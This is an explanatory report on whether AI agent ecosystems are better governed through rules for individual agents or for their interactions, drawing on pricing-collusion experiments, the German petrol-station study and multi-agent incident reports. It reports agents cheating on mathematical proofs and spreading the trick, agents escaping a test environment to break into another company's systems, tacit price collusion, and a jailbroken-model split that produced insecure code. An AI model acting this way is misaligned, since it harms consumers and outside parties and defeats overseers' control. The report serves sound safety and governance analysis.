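# Governing AI agent ecosystems: rules for individual agents or for the interactions between them

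## What is an AI agent ecosystem, and what would governing it mean?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. An AI agent ecosystem is a population of agents that affect one another, together with their owners and the infrastructure they share. Companies use agents to write software, process insurance claims and answer customers, and some people use them to shop or check in for flights. As more people and firms use agents, the agents more often exchange messages and trade with one another.

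Most safety work has considered agents one at a time, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). Testing, permissions and human oversight usually apply to individual agents. But some harms come from the way agents affect each other, and a regulator who hopes to prevent them has to decide whether to set rules for each agent and the firm responsible for it, or for agents' interactions and shared infrastructure.

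### From one agent to a system of agents

Definitions of an agent differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products as they stood on 31 December 2025, uses four working tests instead of choosing one definition. A product had to do most of a task without a person steering it. It had to break a broad goal into steps, which in practice meant independently making at least three tool calls (requests to other programs, such as search engines or payment services). It also had to be able to change something outside the conversation, and to handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. Software that reads a calendar, finds a flight and pays for it would probably pass, but a chatbot that only answers questions fails because it changes nothing outside the conversation.

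An AI agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in that it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's full report for the department, describes the loop as repeated planning, acting and observing. The AI model plans the next step. Surrounding software turns that plan into an action, such as a search or an email, and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to plan again. The loop lets an agent recover when a step fails, but it also means that anything arriving from outside, including anything another agent wrote, can change what the agent does next.

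Two agents become a system when the behaviour of one depends on the behaviour of the other. For example, two colleagues might each have an AI assistant that manages their diary. The assistants can't talk directly to other agents, but both can move meetings in the same shared calendar, and when one moves a meeting the other has to rearrange around it. Reid and colleagues count any such channel as a link, whether a direct message or a file that both agents can edit, and they hold that a linked system behaves in ways nobody could fully predict from the design of each agent. Links run over shared infrastructure, such as a network, a marketplace or a common store of data, and rules can apply to that infrastructure as well as to the agents on it.

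Agents can also depend on the same models without being connected to each other. Nearly every product in the index ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could turn up in many companies' agents on the same day.

### Who stands behind an agent

Software cannot pay damages, so it matters which people and companies build and use it. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to use, and the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. One firm can be all three, as when a software company builds a coding agent and runs it on its own code.

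More often, different companies fill these roles. HubSpot, a business software company, sells Breeze, which other businesses use to assemble agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the underlying models. The customer fills in the templates and decides whether an action needs a person's approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. As Staufer and colleagues point out, neither therefore fully controls the finished agent or fully sees what the other contributed. They found the same pattern across the market, with responsibility spread so widely that no single company clearly bears it.

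An agent's principal is the party it acts for, which is not always the user. A customer-service agent talks to the customer but acts for the company. If the customer sends their own agent to ask for a refund, the two agents dealing with each other represent different principals, whose interests differ.

### Three settings, and who can act in each

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least amount of governance that any two agents in them have in common.

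Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. In their example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on in plain prose to another agent that makes the bookings. The message leaves out the departure airport and the class of fare. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The company can fix this without anyone else's consent because it controls both agents and the channel between them. It can make the chatbot fill in a form with a field for the airport, so that the booking agent stops and asks when the field is empty.

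Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator. An online marketplace is a familiar example. Major retailers already use software that changes their prices many times a day in response to rivals' live prices, and the marketplace's owner sets the terms on which they all trade. A retailer can adjust its own agent but cannot inspect or switch off a rival's, whereas the owner can influence every participant through those terms and through the platform itself. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

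In open environments, agents interact without a common authority. For example, a traveller's personal agent, running on the open-source framework OpenClaw, might go to an airline's website to check the traveller in. No register lists which agents are acceptable, and neither side can be sure who is behind the other. The airline can control only its own systems, and the traveller can, more or less, control only the personal agent. An organisation in this position can limit its agent's tools and goals so that a stranger has little to exploit, or it can give the agent more freedom but have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option requires registries and credentials that are still immature. Standards bodies, industry groups and governments need to build them, since no single firm can compel the rest.

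The boundaries between these settings are less clear than they seem. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a setting by choosing to operate there, but they also warn that a service built for human customers becomes a system of agents as soon as one customer sends an agent instead. The company running the service has not chosen that change and may not notice it. For 21 of the 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of whether the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

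### What organisations have deployed so far

For now, most business agents work in the easier conditions. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that two patterns dominated in mid-2026. Many agents were internal assistants for coding, research or scheduling, whose output a person can review, or a program can check if it is code. The others dealt with customers, but within tight limits. They extracted information from submitted documents, or answered queries from a handbook and refused when the handbook had no answer. When such a product contained several agents, one usually handed the whole case to the next and stopped, so there were few exchanges between agents that could go wrong.

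Deliberate coordination was rare even inside one company. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Between companies, several of the leading examples still have people on one side. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers' negotiators are human. These findings come from conversations with a small group (the authors thank ten people for them), so they are a better guide to the kinds of agent in use than to how many there are.

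Of the 30 products in the index, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Only 6 supported Agent2Agent, a standard for connecting agents to each other, and all 6 were platforms for businesses.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which are largely internal work.

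Systems of several agents may be spreading faster than that. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) covered 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion and found that 6% were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. In the third quarter KPMG put the figure at 25%, while the share deploying any agents rose from 53% to 62%. But much of the fourfold jump could come from firms switching between two similar categories. The Q2 survey counted another 18% separately as orchestrating several agents across workflows, which is hard to distinguish from the first category, and the two together already made up 24%. KPMG's figures also don't show whether any of these agents deal with agents outside the firm. The uses described in the Q2 survey involved connecting a company's own departments.

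Consumers' agents most often encounter companies that never invited them while shopping, though the sums involved are still small. The research firm eMarketer, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), forecast that agents would complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. By comparison, Amazon's online stores took in $68.5 billion in the third quarter. In a survey by the identity management company Okta, 67% of respondents said they were unlikely to let an agent finish a purchase without reviewing it. Payment companies are still preparing for agents to make purchases. Reid and colleagues note that since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and both the shop and the bank can see that an agent made the purchase.

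### The two approaches

Individual-agent controls are rules and safeguards that apply to one model, agent or deployment at a time. Spending limits and human approval are two examples. Digiday reported that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needs the user's consent before sensitive steps such as checkout. Neither control requires knowing who or what the agent is dealing with.

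Interaction rules govern how agents deal with each other or the infrastructure they share. A marketplace could require every agent on it to use one message format, in which words such as "deadline" and "authorised" have an agreed meaning. Its operator could also install a circuit breaker, which halts activity automatically when a danger signal crosses a set limit, for example when many sellers' prices start to move in step. Some proposals combine interaction rules with rules for individual agents. For example, a credential that ties an agent to an accountable owner belongs to one agent, but it is useless unless other parties check it.

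Platform owners already make blunt interaction rules. For example, Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its retail site. Amazon earned $20 billion from advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, and a shopper who sends an agent may never see the adverts. Whatever Amazon's reasons were, a platform's rule about agents can serve its business as well as people's safety.

Supporters of interaction rules start from a claim in the Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that individually safe agents can still form an unsafe system. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in its *New Memo* from a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the resulting risks. Those who would rather start with individual agents can reply that the basic work on those agents is far from done.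 Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 products had disclosed no internal safety results.

Rules for individual agents and rules for their interactions can be combined. A marketplace with a circuit breaker still needs tested agents, and Reid and colleagues treat controls on single agents as necessary everywhere, though insufficient once agents interact in open settings. The dispute is over emphasis, order and who pays. They argue that shared identity systems and circuit breakers are cheaper to build while the open setting is still forming, and may be impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on it. A sceptic could reply that, by their own snapshot, few organisations have yet connected their agents to anyone else's, so rules written now may fit later interactions badly.

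Deciding who should pay is harder. A firm that tests its own agent pays for the testing and gets much of the benefit. But a registry of agent identities, or a halt mechanism that works across several platforms, also benefits firms that contributed nothing to it. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single deployer or platform operator can supply the funding and standards work that such systems would need.

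## Can agents that are each safe make an unsafe system?

On a hypothetical lake, several companies use AI agents to run their fishing boats. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents take their catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. A regulator tests one agent, confirms that it never takes more than 12 tonnes a month, and approves it.

Four such agents can fish indefinitely. They take 48 tonnes a month, leaving 52, and the stock is back at 100 by the next month. If a fifth company sends an identical agent, the catch rises to 60 tonnes and leaves 40, which regrow only to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which regrow to 40, and the agents take all 40 in the third month.

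All five agents kept to the limit. The fifth is no more at fault than the others, because the stock would have survived if any one of them had never fished. Removing one after the first month would not save the stock, because the other four would start from 80 tonnes instead of 100 and empty the lake in the fourth month. The same limit can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on how many other agents are fishing and how many fish are left, and the regulator's test covered neither.

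Researchers call a property compositional if a system has it whenever every part has it. Safety is not compositional in the lake example. Software engineers have known about similar problems for decades. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites research on patches and features that pass their own checks but fail when combined. On a telephone line, for example, call waiting and call forwarding can each work alone but conflict when a customer turns on both and a call arrives while the line is busy.

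### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures between agents by how far the agents' goals agree and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe as long as everyone uses the same side. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a designer can build a strong player without knowing the opponent, because the best strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. Agents with a shared goal have no such guarantee, because there may be many good solutions, each of which works only if the other agents have chosen it too.

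Hammond and colleagues showed that agents can fail together even when each follows a correct rule. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but some situations leave no time to communicate, and in unfamiliar ones agents may not realize they need to coordinate. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine agents running an experiment on dangerous pathogens. If the agents operating the equipment fail to coordinate on biosafety, they could release the pathogens by accident.

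Conflict arises when agents' goals overlap only partly. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could be made better for one party without making another worse off. The empty lake is a conflict in this sense. If all five agents took 10 tonnes a month, half the stock would remain each time and the fishing could continue indefinitely. But if only one agent cuts back to 10, the stock still runs out in the third month, so that agent's owner gives up fish and gets nothing in return. Groups of language models have emptied simulated lakes in a similar way.

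An agent can help make a system unsafe by serving its user well. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one diner, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. The SIPRI essay describes a more dangerous case in which two states deploy agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get further, the defending agent learns that striking back works better than waiting, and each gives the other reason to escalate.

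Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road let software set their prices. A station that cuts its price normally wins customers from the other, but if the rival's software matches every cut within minutes, the cut wins few customers and reduces the profit on every litre. Both programs can therefore learn to keep prices high without communicating, making an agreement or being told to, which is called tacit collusion. This is probably what happened in Germany, where one study found that petrol stations' margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms.

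More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues warn that they could make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from a clash between the agents' goals and what people want from the group. For example, an agent that pursues its owner's profit more skilfully is also better at finding the high price that collusion would produce.

### Capabilities that only the group has

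Developers often judge a model's safety partly by what it is unable to do. A group of agents can undermine that judgement by combining abilities that are harmless separately. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the data alone, but they can if the first passes the records to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities, two harmless ones and a forbidden one that requires both. A safety check that only examines where each capability leads on its own will miss this case. The paper presents its counterexample as deliberately simple, and the proof does not establish how often real agents have such complementary capabilities.

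*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea much further. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will first arrive as a single model, which its developer could test and fit with safeguards.

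They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses trends. It then combines the results. The group can produce a financial analysis, although none of its members could do so alone. With enough agents of enough kinds, and a way for them to find each other, the range of tasks could in principle grow to cover most of what people do.

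The reason to expect this is largely economic. Using the most capable model for every job is expensive, so businesses buy cheaper specialist agents and need software to send each task to the right one. Common standards such as Agent2Agent make agents easier to connect. If connecting them remains expensive, Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse and the risk to fall. If the cost drops close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. The change could also be sudden, for instance if someone introduced a coordinating agent that was much better at dividing up work.

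A patchwork of agents might reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, because the change could be gradual and the patchwork might have no owner. A single model, by contrast, has a release date and a developer who can test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks beyond any of their members, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also propose safeguards, mostly in the design of the markets where agents trade.

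Recent results support part of the hypothesis. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. But these were one company's agents, and the company had trained some of its models alongside other agents and given them tools for messaging each other. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about unplanned general ability, and they acknowledge that a developer who assembles a modular system on purpose can build in safeguards. OpenAI's result is good evidence that groups can do more than their members, but much weaker evidence that agents from unrelated companies would combine into a generally capable system without anyone intending it.

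Some of the evidence that groups of models have dangerous abilities also needs careful interpretation. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write code with security flaws. They sent the difficult but innocent parts of the job to Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to Llama 2 70B, a weaker one. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, against less than 3% for either model alone. Testing Claude by itself would not have revealed this. However, the researchers planned the combination themselves, and they had first jailbroken Llama, or bypassed its safeguards, so only one of the two models was safe in the ordinary sense.

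### Careful agents can lose ground to careless ones

A population of safe agents may not stay safe. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate this with a story in which a hundred fishing boats set out and hear over the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

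Careless AI agents can become the majority without any agent changing its behaviour, because developers, businesses and consumers decide which agents to keep, copy or replace. Hammond and colleagues call the effect of these choices selection pressure. If careless agents finish more work for the same money, owners have a reason to switch to them. If a tenth of the remaining careful owners in the harbour switched after each trip, careless boats would be in the majority after six trips.

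The story assumes that some agents are careless to begin with, so it cannot prove that safe agents make an unsafe system. But the assumption is realistic. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on agents that escape human control, points out that no one can simply make every AI company in the world use alignment methods, which are meant to get an AI system to act on the values and wishes of the people it serves. A firm that trains its agents carefully should therefore expect them to meet agents that other developers trained less carefully.

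Whether competition favours careless agents depends on whom they harm. The boats harm whales, which are not their customers. But if a careless agent leaks its own user's data, the user has good reason to replace it with a careful one, so competition favours caution. Competition should encourage carelessness most when the harm falls on outsiders who cannot tell whose agent caused it.

Bariach and Law compare agents' situation to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a common authority. They argue that law, reputation and social norms reward people for restraint at least some of the time, and that agents have nothing similar yet. The comparison slightly overstates the lawlessness, since the companies that own agents are subject to law even if the software is not. Bariach and Law also accept that safer agents probably make the ecosystem safer, and they want work on agents'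 shared environment to receive as much investment as alignment, without replacing it.

### What "safe" has to mean

One objection to the lake example is that an agent that helps to empty a lake was never safe, and the regulator judged it safe only because the test was too narrow. If "safe" means that an agent never contributes to a collective harm, whichever other agents are present, then safe agents make a safe system more or less by definition.

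The objection is correct, but hardly any useful agent could meet that definition. A limit of 10 tonnes protects the lake from five agents but not from six. Even a limit of 1 tonne fails once there are 51 agents, which empty the lake in the sixth month. The only fixed limit that is safe in every fleet is zero, which would make a fishing agent useless.

An agent that checks how full the lake is can do better. Suppose it takes 12 tonnes when the lake is full and nothing otherwise. Five such agents take 60 tonnes, wait a month while the stock recovers, and fish again. Even eight can share the lake, although after taking 96 tonnes they have to wait four months. But if nine find the lake full, they empty it at once. Improving the individual agent has therefore raised the safe number from four to eight. Going further requires the agents to take turns or to know how many others there are, and for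 that they need something outside any one agent, such as a register of boats or a harbour authority.

Safety in this fuller sense depends on both the agent and its surroundings, so nobody can certify it by testing the agent alone. A regulator could test the agent alongside many different fleets, but the results would apply only to similar fleets.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result, that no list of approved individual agents can permit all the safe pairs and only those. For example, an ecosystem might contain numbered messengers and numbered runners. A messenger only sends its own number to its partner. A runner starts a dangerous program only if its partner sends it the runner's own number, so testing a runner by itself never triggers the program. Messenger 1 is therefore safe with runner 2, and messenger 2 is safe with runner 1. A list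 that permits both pairs must include all four agents, so it also permits messenger 1 to work with runner 1, which starts the dangerous program.

A regulator could still write a more cautious list, for example by banning every runner. Many people would also say that a runner is simply a dangerous agent that hasn't been triggered yet, and that regulators should inspect agents more closely. So the theorem doesn't rule out approving agents one at a time, but regulators would have to reject some agents that would have done no harm with the agents they actually interacted with.

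The paper also shows that, within its formal model, someone could check whether any particular team will ever call a dangerous program, because a team that has not done so within a certain number of steps never will. But the bound on that number has the form Nⁿ, where n is the number of agents. If N were only 1,000, checking two agents could take a million steps, and checking five could take a million billion. On an open network, where agents come and go, the team would have changed long before the check finished.

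Individual agents still matter, though *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the pattern of connections between agents is the main thing that determines whether a system is safe, and that current work on alignment has the wrong target. For example, the order in which agents speak can change the group's answer, and later agents can repeat an early mistake. But there is also evidence that the choice of model matters a great deal. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which different models played the same repeated game, where agents gain if they cooperate. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, while groups of Gemini agents often fell below 60%.

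### Faults that spread, and failures without a faulty agent

An emergent failure is a harm that arises from agents' interactions and cannot be traced to a fault in any one agent. The lake and the petrol stations are examples. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists such behaviour separately from cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others and does more damage than that agent could have done alone. Repairing the agent that made the original error would prevent a cascading failure. In the lake example, no agent is faulty, so the owners have to change the terms on which all of them fish.

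Spreading errors seem to be the more common of the two. Reid and colleagues write that many of the failures they examine, though not all, are single-agent failures that interaction passes on or amplifies. Google DeepMind produced a clear case when it set 100 agents to work on unsolved mathematical conjectures, as The Indian Express reported in *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026). Within an hour, some of the agents had found a way to cheat and were passing it on to others through a shared library and direct messages. Other agents used the same channels to expose false proofs and warn their peers, so shutting the channels down would also have removed a defence.

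Small errors can also accumulate until they matter. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly and tested after each round how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite, which a reviewer looking at a single article might well accept. A stricter standard for each agent would help a lot here. If each rewrite lost only 1%, the share after eight would still be about 89%.

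People disagree about whether the best-known incident was a group problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. About 1,200 agents divided up the work, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026). One commenter in an online discussion, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, argued that no group dynamic was needed to explain the attack, because each agent already prioritized reaching its goal over obeying the law or avoiding damage.

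Dividing the work probably made the agents' attack more effective. But David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told CBS News that OpenAI had removed the agents' usual guardrails for the test. Nobody had certified the agents as safe in that condition, so the attack is weak evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe system.

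## What do experiments and real incidents show?

To show that a harm comes from interaction, a researcher has to observe the same agents with different partners. If an agent behaves acceptably alone, or with one kind of partner, but does damage with another, the harm depends on the partner. Few studies make this comparison cleanly. Pricing research comes closest, partly because economists can calculate what competing sellers should charge and measure how far agents' prices differ from that.

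### Sellers in simulated markets

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. They could not communicate, yet they learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. If one cut its price, the other cut its price too, and after a while both went back to the high price. This response left a seller with little to gain from undercutting.

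Economists still argue about what the result proves. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work suggesting that similar prices can appear simply because the programs have not tried enough alternatives. It was also unclear whether firms would ever use Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or price wars or revealing that the competitor was software. The product cost 1 to make. Two competing sellers would each have charged about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both would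 have charged about 1.93.

Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. A regulator reading either set would find nothing objectionable, yet both led to prices above the competitive level. One version repeated that the agent should protect profit, and the sellers' total profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. The other pointed out that a lower price usually increases sales volume, and prices were markedly lower. Agents given the first version also stated this when asked, so the extra sentence probably changed what they focused on when setting prices.

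The agents wrote plans to themselves between rounds, and some of these plans included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected behaviour, the researchers returned to an early round of their runs and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then chose a substantially higher price. This is better evidence of the notes' effect than an agent's own explanation, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

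Fish and colleagues have since found the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. But in some of the original runs, prices ended above even the monopoly price, where both sellers earn less than they could. Some of the high prices may therefore have come from poor judgement, which better models could correct, rather than from skilful coordination.

### Different goals, models and numbers of sellers

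Real competitors rarely run identical agents with identical goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these conditions one at a time, mostly with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. They told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others over a short one.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
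|---|---|
| Two long-term agents | 22% |
| Two short-term agents | about 0% |
| One long-term and one short-term agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One long-term agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both long-term | 21% |
| Three long-term agents | 36% |
| Four long-term agents | 11% |
| Five long-term agents | 3% |

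Pairs of short-term agents priced competitively, so the high prices were not just this model's default. When the two agents had different goals or data, the price increase was less than half as large. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model tended to set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Collusion almost disappeared with five sellers. The profit from undercutting helps explain why. In Lee's four-seller version of the market, sellers who all charge the monopoly price of 2.05 earn 0.20 each per round. If one of them drops its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each, about what they would earn under ordinary competition.

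Lee filled this market with the cheapest models from four companies, in 11 combinations, and ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

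Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Markets that contained Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest price and others priced just below it. Gemini earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that did this. Markets that contained Claude were less collusive. Only a market with one agent from each company was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

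A rule that made competitors use different companies' models would therefore offer little protection by itself. Keppo and colleagues recommend diversity, but their evidence for it concerns goals, data and types of algorithm. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and in both, DeepSeek models colluded only weakly in groups of four. Lee's agents also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, whereas a firm that let an agent set its prices would probably use a higher one.

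Lee's figures give some support to testing models individually, because the tendency to hold prices up varied widely between models. But such a test has to include other sellers, and Claude's tendency depended on which sellers it faced.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market where two sellers choose how much of two products to supply. They ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes, according to Lee. A ban written into the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

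### Petrol stations in Germany

Firms seldom announce what software sets their prices, so field evidence is hard to get. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software, which became widely available there in 2017. They looked for sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices each day and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test.

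*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that adopting pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by about 15%. Stations that buy the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as facing stronger demand. To account for this, Clark and Ershov predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters help to pay for new technology.

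Stations without a local competitor saw no such rise. That counts against the innocent explanation that the software simply predicts demand better, because a monopolist would benefit from better predictions too. In markets with two or three stations, margins went up only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. (The 28% that Hammond and colleagues quote for two-station markets comes from a 2020 draft.)

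The software had no visible effect on margins when only one station used it, but a large effect when its neighbours did too. An inspector who examined a single station's program would have had little reason to object. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no quicker to follow an increase. This is what one would expect if the software made undercutting pointless.

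The study cannot show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. A regulator could start with the vendor if there was only one, but would have no obvious company to start with if programs from unrelated vendors had learned to respond to each other. The software of 2017 was not a language model, so the study demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often today's agents would reproduce it.

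Pricing programs have also gone wrong without profiting anyone. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices based on each other's, and the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23,698,655.93 (Baronchelli, 2026, *Who governs the swarm?*). Either program would have been harmless if the other seller had kept its prices fixed.

### Shared habits and shared resources

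Interacting agents can also develop preferences as a group that they lack individually. In *Science Advances*, Ashery, Baronchelli and a colleague described a game in which agents meet in pairs, each picks a name from a list, and both earn a reward if the names match. No agent sees the whole group, but over many meetings the groups settled on a shared name. Baronchelli writes that a group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed it individually.

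This could happen, for example, if new agents choose between two names evenly but, after a failed match, are slightly more likely to stick with the first name than with the second. A test of new agents would find no bias. But in a large group, failed matches would gradually shift agents towards the first name, which would then succeed more often and spread.

Baronchelli concludes that an inspector could examine every agent and miss the preference that the group ends up with. That is true if the inspector tests only agents with no history. Testing agents with different histories might reveal the preference, but the number of possible histories grows quickly, and the inspector would still have to work out how a small preference in individual agents affects a group. It is harmless for agents to settle on a shared name, but the worry is that they might settle in the same way on, say, which kinds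 of customer to take seriously.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues used a set of simulations called GovSim to test whether agents can share a resource. In one simulation, five agents fish a lake much like the imaginary one described earlier, and they can talk after each month's catch. Across 15 language models, even the best model sustained its resources for the full simulated year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could not talk did worse. Results clearly improved when each agent was prompted to ask what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

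Both kinds of remedy helped. The discussion channel is part of the agents' shared environment, and the prompt changes each agent separately. The survival rates are weak evidence about current agents because the models are more than two years old. In a real fishery, an agent's owner could leave out such a prompt.

### Bargaining through a weaker agent

People can lose money through an agent that works well if the other party's agent is better. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested this in December 2025 with 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then posted items and haggled on an office messaging system for a week without consulting anyone. In the one run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees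 handed over the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

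The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06, and those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Baronchelli's explanation, that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got, does not quite fit this experiment. The survey showed participants the results of all four runs, without saying which model had represented them, and even then only a modest majority of the 28 preferred what Opus had got them. But ordinary customers do face the problem Baronchelli describes.

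No agent malfunctioned, but Haiku's users ended up with less money than they would have with Opus, and a safety test of Haiku would not have revealed this. The size of the effect is uncertain. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but that gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for identical items, so it probably partly reflects differences in the goods sold. The traders were also colleagues who had volunteered and had little at stake, and every agent was a version of Claude. Losses could be larger in a market of strangers where some sellers try to exploit weak agents.

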